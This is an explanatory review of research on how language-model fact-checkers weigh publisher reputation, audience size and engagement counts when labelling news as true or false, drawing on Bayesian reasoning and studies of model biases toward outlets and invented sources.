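# How source reputation and audience engagement lead language models to accept false news

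## How a language model labels news, and when a source's reputation is fair evidence

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether a statement is true. Current systems usually get the verdict from a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write answers to instructions, called prompts. A language model in this role is called a judge, and its verdict, such as true, false or unsure, is called a veracity label.

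The prompt often contains more than the claim. It may also give the publisher's name, the size of its readership, or the number of likes on the post containing the claim. Such details are cues, meaning information that accompanies a claim but is not evidence about its content. A cue can still bear on whether the claim is true, because some publishers check their stories and others do not. The important comparison is between how much a cue should change the model's verdict and how much it does.

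### From a claim to a verdict

Professional fact-checkers, such as those at PolitiFact in the United States, can spend hours or days on one claim. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, divide the work into stages that software can take over. Claim detection picks out statements whose truth the public would want to know, such as a figure for COVID-19 cases in January, and leaves out statements like "water is wet". Evidence retrieval finds documents that support or contradict the statement. Claim verification produces a verdict and a justification for readers. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a series of shared research tasks, adds a search for earlier fact-checks of the same claim.

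Guo and colleagues point out that most systems rely on evidence from a collection presumed trustworthy, such as Wikipedia, and count a claim as true if it agrees with that collection. Because nobody has assessed the evidence itself, many of these systems answer "supported" or "refuted" where a newspaper would write "true" or "false". On the open web, evidence can't be presumed trustworthy, so the search engine, a fixed rule or the judge has to determine which documents are credible.

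*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines where a recent fact-checker goes wrong. The program searches a store of passages by shared words and by similarity of meaning, and keeps at most 40. A small model ranks these by how well they match the claim, and at most eight of the best go to the judge, a larger model, along with the claim. The judge returns one of four labels (supported, refuted, not enough information, conflicting evidence), a stance and a confidence score for each passage, and a written justification. Fixed rules then check the reply. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.

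In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues made searching easy by using small stores built from the evidence that human annotators had relied on. The judge received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although the judge had the full evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the judge declined to say true or false; in the other 18, the checking rules overturned its definite verdict. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim but entered "supported" as its verdict, and the rules changed the label to "not enough information". So the system can give the wrong label even when the judge has the right evidence and describes it correctly. Searching also matters, since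 accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when the researchers replaced the small stores with full collections.

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question, is generally more accurate than asking the model without them. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports results for both on AVeriTeC, a set of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Without any evidence, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, chose the right one of four labels for 53.2% of claims. InFact, a system that used the same model with a store of web articles, reached 72.4%.

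### Labelling an article from its text alone

A simpler set-up gives the judge only the article, so it must rely on the wording and whatever it learned in training. Guo and colleagues distinguish this task, fake-news detection, from fact-checking because it covers whole articles and may involve judging more than truth, such as whether a piece is satire. Researchers also use this set-up as a control. For example, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) includes models that see only the claim, to measure how well they can guess the label without evidence.

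Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, ran the task on four models. The prompt asked for a label ("real" or "fake"), a credibility score between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence reason. The articles came from GossipCop, the celebrity-news part of a research collection called FakeNewsNet. These are the counts for one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, on entertainment stories, with the two rows taken from separate runs of the same prompt:

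| | Judge answered "real" | Judge answered "fake" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 1,172 | 249 (false rejections) | 1,421 |
| Fake articles | 169 (false acceptances) | 178 | 347 |

A false acceptance is a false claim that the judge labels true, and a false rejection is a true claim that the judge labels false. (Lai calls a false rejection a "false positive", because there "fake" counts as the positive finding.) DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 169 of the 347 false claims, a false acceptance rate of 48.7%, and rejected 249 of the 1,421 true claims, a false rejection rate of 17.5%. Its overall accuracy of 76% doesn't show this difference. A judge that labelled every article true would have scored 80% without detecting any false claims.

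An answer of "unsure" is neither a false acceptance nor a false rejection, so a model that always answered "unsure" would have error rates of zero but be useless. An evaluation therefore has to report the share of "unsure" answers alongside both error rates. It also has to report how stable the labels are. When Lai reran the same prompt on the 249 wrongly rejected articles, with the model's randomness set to zero, 94 of them got a different label.

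Lai's design did not include publishers' names, but the type of journalism still seems to have affected the labels. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 17.5% of real entertainment stories but only 7.4% of real hard news from the same collection. GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed little or none. GPT-5.2 rejected 22% of a set of 50 entertainment stories in their original form and 32% after they were rewritten in a sober news style. Lai then sorted 85 of the false rejections by the main reason the model had given. In 21 cases it was distrust of entertainment journalism in general, and in 29 it was that nobody could verify claims about private life. These stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced the labels, as the Labor Day case shows, but they fit the gap between the two genres.

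### Where names, audience sizes and reaction counts enter the prompt

Some cues reach a judge with the claim, and others come with the evidence. *AVeriTeC* (2023) records the speaker, publisher, date and most relevant location for each claim, and a developer can paste any of these into the prompt. Its annotators also had to support each answer with a link to a web page, and a web address usually identifies the publisher even when the text does not.

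Experimenters add the cue themselves so that they can change it without changing anything else. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) show a model two tables of facts about an invented person. The tables differ in only one entry, such as the date of birth, and the model has to choose between the two versions. One table is labelled "Source: Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", and the other is labelled with a different source or "No source available". This label is a cue to source authority, the standing of a publisher, institution or expert apart from what a given report says. To test popularity, the size of a source's audience, they add a number to the source's name, either a newspaper's circulation (100 to 5,000 for a small paper, 25,000 to 600,000 for a large one) or a social media account's follower count.

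Engagement cues are the displayed counts of an item's likes, shares, comments or views. The model's input includes them when the item is a social media post and the developer passes on the post's whole record instead of only its text.

A cue such as the publisher's name can also affect the label before the model receives the evidence. The system in *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection* (2025) weights each piece of evidence by its credibility and date, and the model then chooses "real", "fake" or "uncertain" based on the weighted evidence. Deleting the publisher's name from the final prompt of such a system would not remove its influence on the label.

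### Why people use the same cues

People judged news by its source long before software did. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes a study at Yale in which students received a booklet of four short articles, each with a source named at the end. For each article, some booklets named a trusted source and others a distrusted one. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated trustworthy.

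Net opinion change was the percentage of students who moved towards the article's position minus the percentage who moved away. It was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The effect varied by topic, from 36% for the trusted source and zero for the distrusted one on the submarine article to a slight reversal on an article about the future of cinemas. Students learned the facts equally well either way, with 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz answers correct, so the source's name affected what they accepted but not how much they learned. Four weeks later the gap had gone, as agreement with the trusted sources had faded and agreement with the distrusted ones had grown, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers still remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source they had distrusted.

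Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, asked when readers rely on the source and when they rely on the argument. In systematic processing, readers work through the arguments, while in heuristic processing they apply a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right or that a view most people reject is probably wrong. Chaiken had students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were swayed by the number of arguments, and the administrator's manner made no difference. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were swayed by the administrator's manner instead. Chaiken argued that simple rules save effort, but that relying on them too much can lead readers to accept conclusions they would have rejected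 on a closer look, and to reject ones they would have accepted.

People now have more rules of thumb for judging news online. Ross Arguedas, Badrinathan and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcuts to trust*, held interviews and focus groups with 232 people in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States about news from outlets they did not know. Participants looked at whether an item had numbers and photographs, how other people had reacted to it, and how the platform ranked or labelled it. One British participant trusted a search result because it had "lots of figures". A Brazilian participant believed a story if three websites carried it.

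A source's reputation can be useful evidence of its reliability. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) cites surveys in which the public's trust in particular outlets closely tracks fact-checkers' ratings of them. It is less clear whether readers use reputation well. The paper pooled experiments with 194,438 participants, and people were no better at telling true news from false in studies that displayed the source than in studies that left it out. This comparison is between different studies, so it is weak evidence about whether showing the source helps. In an experiment reported in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, badges that rated a source's credibility modestly raised belief in true claims and lowered it in false ones. Counts of likes and shares had no significant effect on how accurate people thought a headline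 was in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025).

### Source and audience features in older detectors

Developers deliberately gave earlier detectors the same shortcuts. Some early systems used only the claim itself, and Guo and colleagues explain that a program that looks only at surface patterns misses well-written falsehoods. Information about the source was easy to add.

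LIAR (Wang, 2017) contains 12,836 statements with six grades of truthfulness. According to *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), the speaker's record of true and false statements served as a primary signal for judging a new one. Popat and colleagues (2016, 2017) used the authority and popularity of web domains to predict whether a claim was true. FakeNewsNet, from which Lai later took articles, also recorded how Twitter users had spread each story, and detectors could learn from the pattern of sharing. Systems for detecting rumours (unverified stories in circulation) often used the number of likes and reposts as input.

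Researchers still use a source's reputation to detect fake news. *Fake News Theories* (Cao, Metzger and Zafarani, 2026) turns findings from psychology into inputs for a detector, including the prediction that fake news comes from less reputable sources. Some researchers go further and use people's reactions to a story to judge whether it is true. *The Psychology of Falsehood* (Nandi, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2025) cites the hypothesis that users' reactions to a piece of misinformation often reveal how accurate it is.

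A simple, older detector takes numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight learned from labelled examples, and adds up the results. A developer who thinks the speaker's record counts for too much can look up its weight, or delete that input and retrain the detector. A language model has no separate weight for the publisher's name, which is a few words among thousands. The simplest way to measure its influence is to change the name and see whether the label changes. Judging whether that influence is too large also requires a standard for how large it should be.

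### How much weight a source deserves

Probability theory supplies the standard. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. When a new piece of evidence arrives, Bayes' rule says:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

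Suppose a claim that a city hospital has closed its emergency ward has a 20% chance of being true before any report. A newspaper then runs the story. Judging by its record, the newspaper is ten times more likely to run such a story if it is true than if it is false. Then the judge receives the ward's admissions log, which lists patients from this week. Logs can have wrong dates, but a log like this is twenty times more likely to turn up if the claim is false than if it is true.

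| | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | | 0.25 | 20% |
| After the newspaper's report | 10 | 2.5 | 71% |
| After the admissions log | 1/20 | 0.125 | 11% |

The same calculation can be done by counting claims. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims like this one are true and 800 are false, and the newspaper prints 30% of the true ones and 3% of the false ones. It then prints 60 true stories and 24 false ones, so 71% of the stories it prints (60 out of 84) are true.

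A judge that knows only of the newspaper's report makes no mistake by leaning towards "true". Considering the source can even improve accuracy. Yao and colleagues found that a model answered 120 yes-or-no questions, on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, more accurately when a filter first selected web pages from more authoritative sites. But it would be wrong to keep answering "true" once the log has arrived. The claim would then be more likely true than false only if the newspaper's ratio exceeded 80, eight times what its record supports.

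One wrong label does not prove that the newspaper's name was at fault. The judge would also answer "true" if it had started from a probability above two thirds, or if it had treated the log as weak evidence, with a ratio below 2.5 against the claim. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change only the name and keep the claim and the log the same. If the replacement is an obscure website with a ratio of 2, the probability without the log should drop from 71% to 33%, and a change of label from "true" to "false" is legitimate. With the log, the probability should drop only from 11% to about 2%, and the label should be "false" both times. A label that changes with the publisher is therefore a fault mainly when the other evidence is strong enough to settle whether the claim is true.

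The formula also limits how much a source's good reputation can support an unlikely claim. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability of a claim from 20% to 71%, but from 1% to only about 9%. An extraordinary report can therefore be probably wrong even if it comes from a newspaper that deserves its reputation on ordinary news. If true and false posts collect likes and shares at the same rate, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the count should not change the verdict. If false posts collect more, a high count is evidence against the claim.

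Multiplying ratios in this way is correct only when each item is independent evidence. If the newspaper had based its story on the same admissions log, the judge could not count the story and the log as separate evidence. A second outlet that only reprints the story also adds no evidence. In practice, the judge has to estimate the ratios, which differ between outlets and between subjects. A language model has to estimate them from what it learned about each publisher in training.

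## What models believe about news outlets

A publisher's name can change whether a model labels a story true or false only if the model associates something with that name. If a model's training text hardly mentioned an outlet, adding the outlet's name to the prompt should make little difference. Researchers have looked for such associations by asking models to rate outlets, and by offering models articles from different outlets and recording which they pick.

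Most of the rating studies check the models' answers against one of two services whose staff assess news sites. NewsGuard considers criteria such as editorial standards, correction policies and transparency. Media Bias/Fact Check grades an outlet's factual reporting and political leaning, and rates its credibility based on its accuracy, bias, traffic and age.

### Asking models to rate outlets

In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues asked three models to classify 2,302 English-language news sites as "reliable" or "unreliable". NewsGuard had rated 1,196 of them reliable and 1,106 unreliable. The models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, all released in 2024 and now far behind the best. For each site, the models received the text of the homepage, without examples or a definition of reliability. They also had to state the site's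 political orientation and list keywords explaining their rating.

The models matched NewsGuard's ratings for 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, a third of which GPT-4o mini rated unreliable. For the 977 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated, the models matched more than 90% of the high and low credibility ratings. But GPT-4o mini rated 75% of the medium-credibility sites unreliable and Llama 66%, while Gemini split them almost evenly between reliable and unreliable. A model that judged individual stories as strictly would wrongly reject many true reports from medium-credibility outlets.

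Loru and colleagues then gave the models each site's web address instead of its homepage. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Gemini's score fell from 0.85 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of the models' success therefore didn't depend on seeing the page, because they already associated the address with a reputation or could infer one from its wording.

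This result also casts doubt on the reasons the models gave for their ratings. They typically described reliable sites with keywords such as "factual reporting", "neutral tone" and "local news", and unreliable ones with "sensationalism", "bias" and "conspiracy theories". In a further test on 71 outlets, Gemini and GPT could open pages, search the web and choose their own criteria, most often transparency and bias. They examined correction policies more often for outlets they went on to rate reliable, and language or tone more often for those they rated unreliable. These criteria are sensible and close to the ones human raters use, but a model with only a web address can't check a site's tone, and its ratings were nearly as good. The models may have given the keywords to explain ratings they would have made anyway.

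Other studies found weaker agreement with experts. Yang and Menczer (2025) had ChatGPT score the credibility of outlets, including non-English and satirical ones. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) reports that those scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with experts' ratings. This is moderate agreement, since a rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

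Mujahid and colleagues' own data set has 4,192 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had graded low, mixed or high for factual reporting. Given only an outlet's name, Llama 3 70B chose the right grade 56.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 51.0%. Answering "high" every time would have been right 57.1% of the time. Llama still inferred something from the names, because it found 79% of the low-graded outlets, while always answering "high" would have found none. However, Media Bias/Fact Check had given a low grade to fewer than half of the outlets that Llama graded "low".

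A single request for a grade also seems to draw out only part of what a model has learned. Mujahid and colleagues put 18 narrower questions about each outlet to GPT-3.5, such as whether the outlet was pro-Trump or where it stood on climate change. They trained a simple classifier to turn the answers into a grade, and it was right 80.6% of the time.

This better system's mistakes were concentrated among outlets with little web traffic. It was also more accurate for American outlets than for others, though some of that gap may exist because Media Bias/Fact Check takes an American view of the news. Both patterns probably arise because training text contains more about large American outlets. A judge's assessment of a publisher is therefore least reliable for small, new or foreign outlets, which human readers are also less likely to know.

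### Whose opinions the ratings match

Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models in Loru and colleagues' study wrongly rated right-leaning ones unreliable much more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. This may be because the models picked up a political bias in training, or because they picked up the opinions of media experts, which are closer to those of the left.

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing models with both experts and voters. They had three models rate 27 American and 20 German outlets, using two wordings in both languages and asking every question ten times. The experts' ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check and the American public's from a YouGov survey that reported each political group separately. These are the rank correlations for the credibility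 of the American outlets:

| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

All three models agreed closely with the experts, and they agreed more with Democrats than with Republicans. The experts also agreed more with Democrats, so Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models' apparent lean to the left could come from following expert opinion. Agreement with experts was even higher for the German outlets, at 0.86 to 0.93.

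The models' agreement with voters may be lower than their agreement with experts partly because the question changed. The experts and the Independents ranked the outlets similarly (0.77), so no single ranking could match the experts at 0.84 and the Independents at only 0.08. The models must have ranked the outlets differently in the two comparisons, and they rated them for factual reporting in one and for trustworthiness in the other.

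Models could also agree closely with experts because they have memorised the experts' ratings, which are on the public web. GPT-oss-120b mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, a site that rates outlets' political leaning, in 1.8% of its explanations. Llama did so in 0.04% and Mixtral never did. A model that had memorised the published ratings would score very well on such a test but could still be unable to assess an outlet that nobody had rated. The same objection applies to the other studies that use these services. But the older models in Mujahid and colleagues' study can't have memorised much of Media Bias/Fact Check, because always answering "high" would have scored at least as well as they did.

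### Prominence and accuracy

An outlet can be famous without being accurate. Ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check at least partly measure accuracy, whereas Yao and colleagues' AuthorityBench tests whether models can identify how prominent a website is. Khurana and colleagues used the same name for an unrelated benchmark about citations.

Yao and colleagues took 10,000 web domains, including news sites, government departments, shops and social media, and used Google's PageRank scores as the correct answers. A page scores highly on PageRank if many other pages link to it, especially if those pages score highly themselves. The score doesn't depend on why someone made a link, so if a hundred newspapers linked to a hoax site to debunk it, the site's score would rise.

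The researchers asked five small and medium-sized open models to score domains from 0 to 9 for authority, which the prompt described in terms of credibility, professionalism, official certification and public recognition. A model saw one domain at a time, two together, or a list of ten. In some runs it saw only the domain names, and in others also a piece of text from each site. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the rank correlations with PageRank were:

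| Domains scored together | Names only | Names and page text |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Ten | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Models ranked sites fairly well from their names alone, and larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones. Adding page text usually made the rankings worse when the model compared several sites. Some smaller models did much worse, and Llama 3 8B fell from 0.66 to 0.27 on lists of ten. Yao and colleagues suggest that a site's authority is separate from how well its pages read, and that long, varied texts in a prompt draw the model's attention to their style.

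Text was not always harmful. It made little difference to most models when they scored one site at a time, and it helped in comparisons between sites with similar PageRank scores. When asked simply which of two such sites had more authority, Qwen3-32B was right 37% of the time with only the names, below the 50% expected by chance, and 73% of the time with the text.

Text also seems more useful for judging accuracy than prominence. In Mujahid and colleagues' study, Llama 3 70B graded factual reporting correctly 68% of the time when the prompt included summaries of an outlet's recent articles, compared with 56.5% from the name. The comparison is rough because, judging from the scores, the run with articles seems to have used a smaller and more balanced set of outlets. Still, the result is unsurprising, since an article can contain visible mistakes but gives little indication of how many other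 sites link to it.

Some of the models' disagreements with PageRank were probably not errors. The website of the education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, has a PageRank of only 2 because few sites link to it, but Qwen3-32B gave it 9. Yao and colleagues think the model was right and PageRank was wrong, because only official bodies can register a government domain. They think the model was wrong to give 6 to Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum with a PageRank of 0 where anyone can post, and they blame the high score on the brand's fame.

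The models thus seem to judge authority by a combination of official standing and fame. Neither is the same as a record of accurate reporting, which a judge needs to estimate a likelihood ratio. A government department is the best source for its own rules, but may be a poor source on whether its policies worked. Even the experts' ratings don't isolate accuracy completely, because Media Bias/Fact Check counts an outlet's traffic and age towards its credibility.

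### When choosing prominent sources helps

Prominence can still be a useful guide if well-known sites are right more often than obscure ones. Yao and colleagues tested this with 120 yes-or-no questions, such as whether vitamin D effectively prevents heart disease and cancer (it does not). For each question they collected ten web pages, deliberately mixing sites with high and low PageRank. A model scored each page's web address for authority, without seeing the question or the text of the pages. It then answered from the one, three or five highest-scoring pages.

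Filtering raised the accuracy of all five models from between 51% and 58% with all ten pages, hardly better than guessing, to between 63% and 77%. Qwen3-14B gained the most, from 58.3% to 76.7%, when it used only the page with the most authoritative address. Choosing the page most relevant to the question reduced its accuracy to 51.7%, and choosing the one that seemed most useful for answering raised it only to 60.0%. So a model can judge sources usefully but fail to apply that judgment when ten conflicting pages are in the prompt. Making the selection a separate step forced the model to apply it.

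The test favours authority because Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which little-known sites often give plausible but wrong answers, so a source's standing was good evidence of which page to believe. The average gain does not show how the filter performs when a prominent source is wrong and an obscure one has the correction. A filter that keeps only the top page would then discard the correction before the model could read it.

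### Choosing between articles from real outlets

A model's stated opinion of an outlet may differ from the way it treats that outlet's articles. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani et al., 2026) measured both in twelve models from six developers. In the direct test, the model was given the names of two outlets and ranked them by journalistic standards. In the indirect test, it was given two articles with equivalent content, each labelled with an outlet, and chose the one it would rather publish. The researchers paired every outlet with every other, balanced the order in which they appeared, and calculated the share of comparisons that each outlet won. If the models had considered only the content in the indirect test, every outlet would have won about half of its comparisons.

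Larger models, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4, had the strongest preferences between outlets, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models showed little preference. Models with strong preferences also ranked the outlets in similar orders, perhaps because they learned from much the same web text. Khan and colleagues tested the simplest version of that explanation by counting how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts did not match the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings.

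One result shows that a cue works only if the model recognises it. GPT-4.1 Nano chose articles labelled "Associated Press Fact Check" 80% of the time, but only 53% when the label was the same organisation's handle on the social network X, @apfactcheck, and 51% when it was the address of its X page. The model apparently did not associate the handle with the agency's reputation. Khan and colleagues warn that, conversely, an impostor could benefit from a trusted source's reputation by choosing a similar enough name.

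The models' direct rankings of outlets often disagreed with the rankings implied by how they treated the outlets' articles. When Khan and colleagues replaced the outlets' names with follower counts, GPT-4.1 Mini ranked accounts with fewer followers higher, but favoured articles from accounts with more followers. Asking a model judge to rate a publisher is therefore a poor substitute for testing its verdicts with and without the publisher's name.

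Khan and colleagues also tested the models on real news, using three AllSides articles for each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They asked the models to pick the best article. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets more strongly when the outlets' names were visible. When the researchers swapped the names between articles, the models' choices shifted with the names, so a right-leaning article did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

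Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found the same pattern in citations. They gave models 1,340 questions about events of 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article on the event, and had them write an answer that cited its sources. The measure was:

**citation preference index = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations) × 100%**

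An index of zero means equal treatment of left-leaning and right-leaning articles. The five models scored between 5.0% and 10.6%, with GPT-4o at 9.2%. The preference for left-leaning articles was consistent but modest, since even the highest score means that about 55% of the citations went to left-leaning articles and 45% to right-leaning ones. Ordinary search programs, which rank articles by how well they match the question, scored between −2.8% and 1.6% on the same material. This suggests that the models did not favor left-leaning articles simply because they answered the questions better.

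Most of the preference disappeared when Dai and colleagues removed the outlets' names, and it almost completely reversed when they swapped the names between the two articles. The models also identified an outlet's politics much more accurately than an article's. GPT-4o identified the political side correctly for 63.6% of articles from the text alone, and for 99.8% from the outlet's name alone. The gap is exaggerated because the correct answers came from AllSides' ratings of whole outlets, which individual articles don't always fit, but the second figure does confirm that the model had learned the outlets' politics.

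The preference also appears when models supply the sources themselves. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), researchers selected ten outlets for models to cite. ChatGPT and Claude cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN most, and rarely cited Fox News or the *New York Post*. The pattern was less clear for Gemini, but 99.4% of its citations went to sources outside the list.

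These choices don't show whether a model believes a claim, since it might prefer to cite the *New York Times* and still reject a false statement printed there. A strong preference between equivalent articles also doesn't prove that the model gives the outlet's name too much weight. The publisher's record is a reasonable basis for choosing between equally good articles, and a model forced to choose can pick a slightly more trusted outlet every time. The swaps on real news are more worrying because the articles differed, yet swapping the outlets' names still changed the models' choices.

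Real outlet names also make it hard to tell what a model is responding to. Replacing Fox News with the BBC changes the outlet's country, age, ownership, politics and fame, as well as what the training text contained about it. To separate these influences, Schuster and colleagues invented sources that could not have appeared in any model's training text and attached them to conflicting reports.

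## Conflicting reports from governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues started with 373 invented people, places, organisations, events, buildings, products and artworks from NeoQA, a collection of fictional news. Each had a table of facts, and the researchers changed one fact at a time to make a rival table. They moved numbers by up to 20% and exact dates by up to a year, and replaced eye colours with others from a list. Where the new value had to fit the rest of the table, as with a person's profession, they used a language model to generate alternatives. One researcher checked every alternative and removed implausible ones, such as a child who was married. This left 7,440 pairs of tables. In one pair, a small business owner, Sarah Kim, was born on 15 October 1986 in one table and on 14 August 1987 in the other.

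The two versions had to be equally believable, or their content would have affected the choice. When models were given the pairs without sources, they picked the altered version 48.7% to 53.6% of the time, so neither version had much of an advantage. The models also couldn't have learned the right answer in training, because the subjects were fictional.

The researchers invented sources of four types: government agencies, newspapers, social media accounts and private individuals. For the newspapers, they inserted fictional place names into common American title patterns, such as "The ... Herald". The social media accounts had names like @GrantedMortal7505. The individuals had common American names, excluding combinations that had a Wikipedia page. In a separate check, every model matched at least 98% of a sample of these names to the right type of source.

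The 13 models were all open-weight, meaning that their developers publish them for anyone to run. They came from four families (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) and had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now well behind the best models.

### Measuring a source preference

Each prompt contained the two tables, a question such as "What is the date of birth of Sarah Kim?", and two answers, A and B. Schuster and colleagues did not use the models' written replies. They read off the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A and B, rescaled them to add up to 1, and compared the result with and without sources:

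**source preference = P(A, tables with sources) − P(A, same tables without sources)**

Here A is the table's answer from the source being studied, such as the civil registry. A positive result means the registry's name added more support for A than the rival source's name added for B. The researchers averaged the results over all pairs and reported the average in percentage points.

Many of the models also favoured a table because of its position in the prompt. The researchers therefore showed every pair in both orders, which made 14,880 prompts for each comparison. Suppose that naming the sources always doubles the odds of the registry's answer. Three models that differ only in how strongly they favour the first table would then get different scores:

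| Chance of choosing the first table, without sources | Registry's table first | Registry's table second | Average source preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% → 67% | 50% → 67% | 16.7 points |
| 75% | 75% → 86% | 25% → 40% | 12.9 points |
| 95% | 95% → 97% | 5% → 10% | 3.5 points |

The source has the same effect on the odds in every row, but the measured preference shrinks as the habit of choosing by position grows. The real models also tended to show weaker source preferences when they had a stronger position habit (a rank correlation of −0.4). Schuster and colleagues conclude that their figures probably understate the models' preferences. A model with a low score may therefore still prefer some sources to others.

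### The ranking of sources

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source of any type to one labelled "No source available". Some of this preference came from the label itself. When the researchers removed the label and the instructions' mention of sources, almost all the models still favoured institutions, but less strongly, and naming an individual had mixed effects.

When both tables had sources, every model's preferences formed a consistent order. A model that preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred governments to individuals. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both governments and newspapers above private individuals and social media accounts. Schuster and colleagues combined the models' orders into an overall ranking using the single transferable vote, with each model's order as a ballot. Governments came first and newspapers second, followed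 by private individuals and social media accounts. Agreement between the models was 0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or replaced the letters A and B with numbers.

A consistent order doesn't mean that the preferences were large. Gemma 3 4B favoured governments over social media accounts by only 3.4 points.

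The ranking is also reasonable for these questions, because the researchers matched the type of agency to the subject. A claim about a person, for example, came from a civil registry, which records facts like dates of birth and is a more sensible source for them than @GrantedMortal7505. But Schuster and colleagues do not claim that models should follow this ranking. They point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that members of marginalised groups can be more credible than an institution on matters that affect them.

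### Popularity and personal characteristics

All the models tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. The less popular accounts had 1 to 99 followers and the more popular ones had 1,000 to 999,999. To test whether large numbers alone caused the preference, the researchers replaced the word "circulation" with "Article ID" and kept the figures. The preference disappeared, so the models were responding to what the numbers meant.

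Whether this preference is a fault depends on whether popular sources are more accurate, which an experiment with invented sources can't establish.

The effect of popularity also varies more than these results suggest. In the follower-count test by Khan and colleagues, some models preferred sources with more followers and others preferred those with fewer. The models also treated "K years old" and "established in year Y" as signs of different prestige, though both give a source's age.

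Personal characteristics had weak effects in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. Most models slightly preferred older people to younger ones, women to men, and people with academic titles to people without. They also slightly preferred newspapers from the same place as the subject of the question. The preference for women is surprising, because in the studies the researchers cite, human readers gave men more credibility. Usernames that looked like real names had no consistent advantage over random ones.

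### What models say about sources and what they choose

The researchers also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any tables. The questions used 20 wordings and covered 15 contrasts, such as government against newspaper or old against young. With 13 models, this gave 195 cases to compare with the models' choices between tables.

In 139 cases, the direct question produced a significantly stronger preference in the same direction. In 38, the preference reversed. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B had favoured tables from younger people over those from older people, but rated older people as more credible when asked. Agreement between models was also higher for the direct question (0.77) than for their choices (0.59). Direct questions thus seem to produce more conventional preferences than the ones that affect a model's answers.

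### When models could decline to answer

In the main experiment, a model had to choose one of the two versions even if it had no reason to prefer either. Schuster and colleagues therefore also ran the experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the correct answer when two contradictory tables have no sources.

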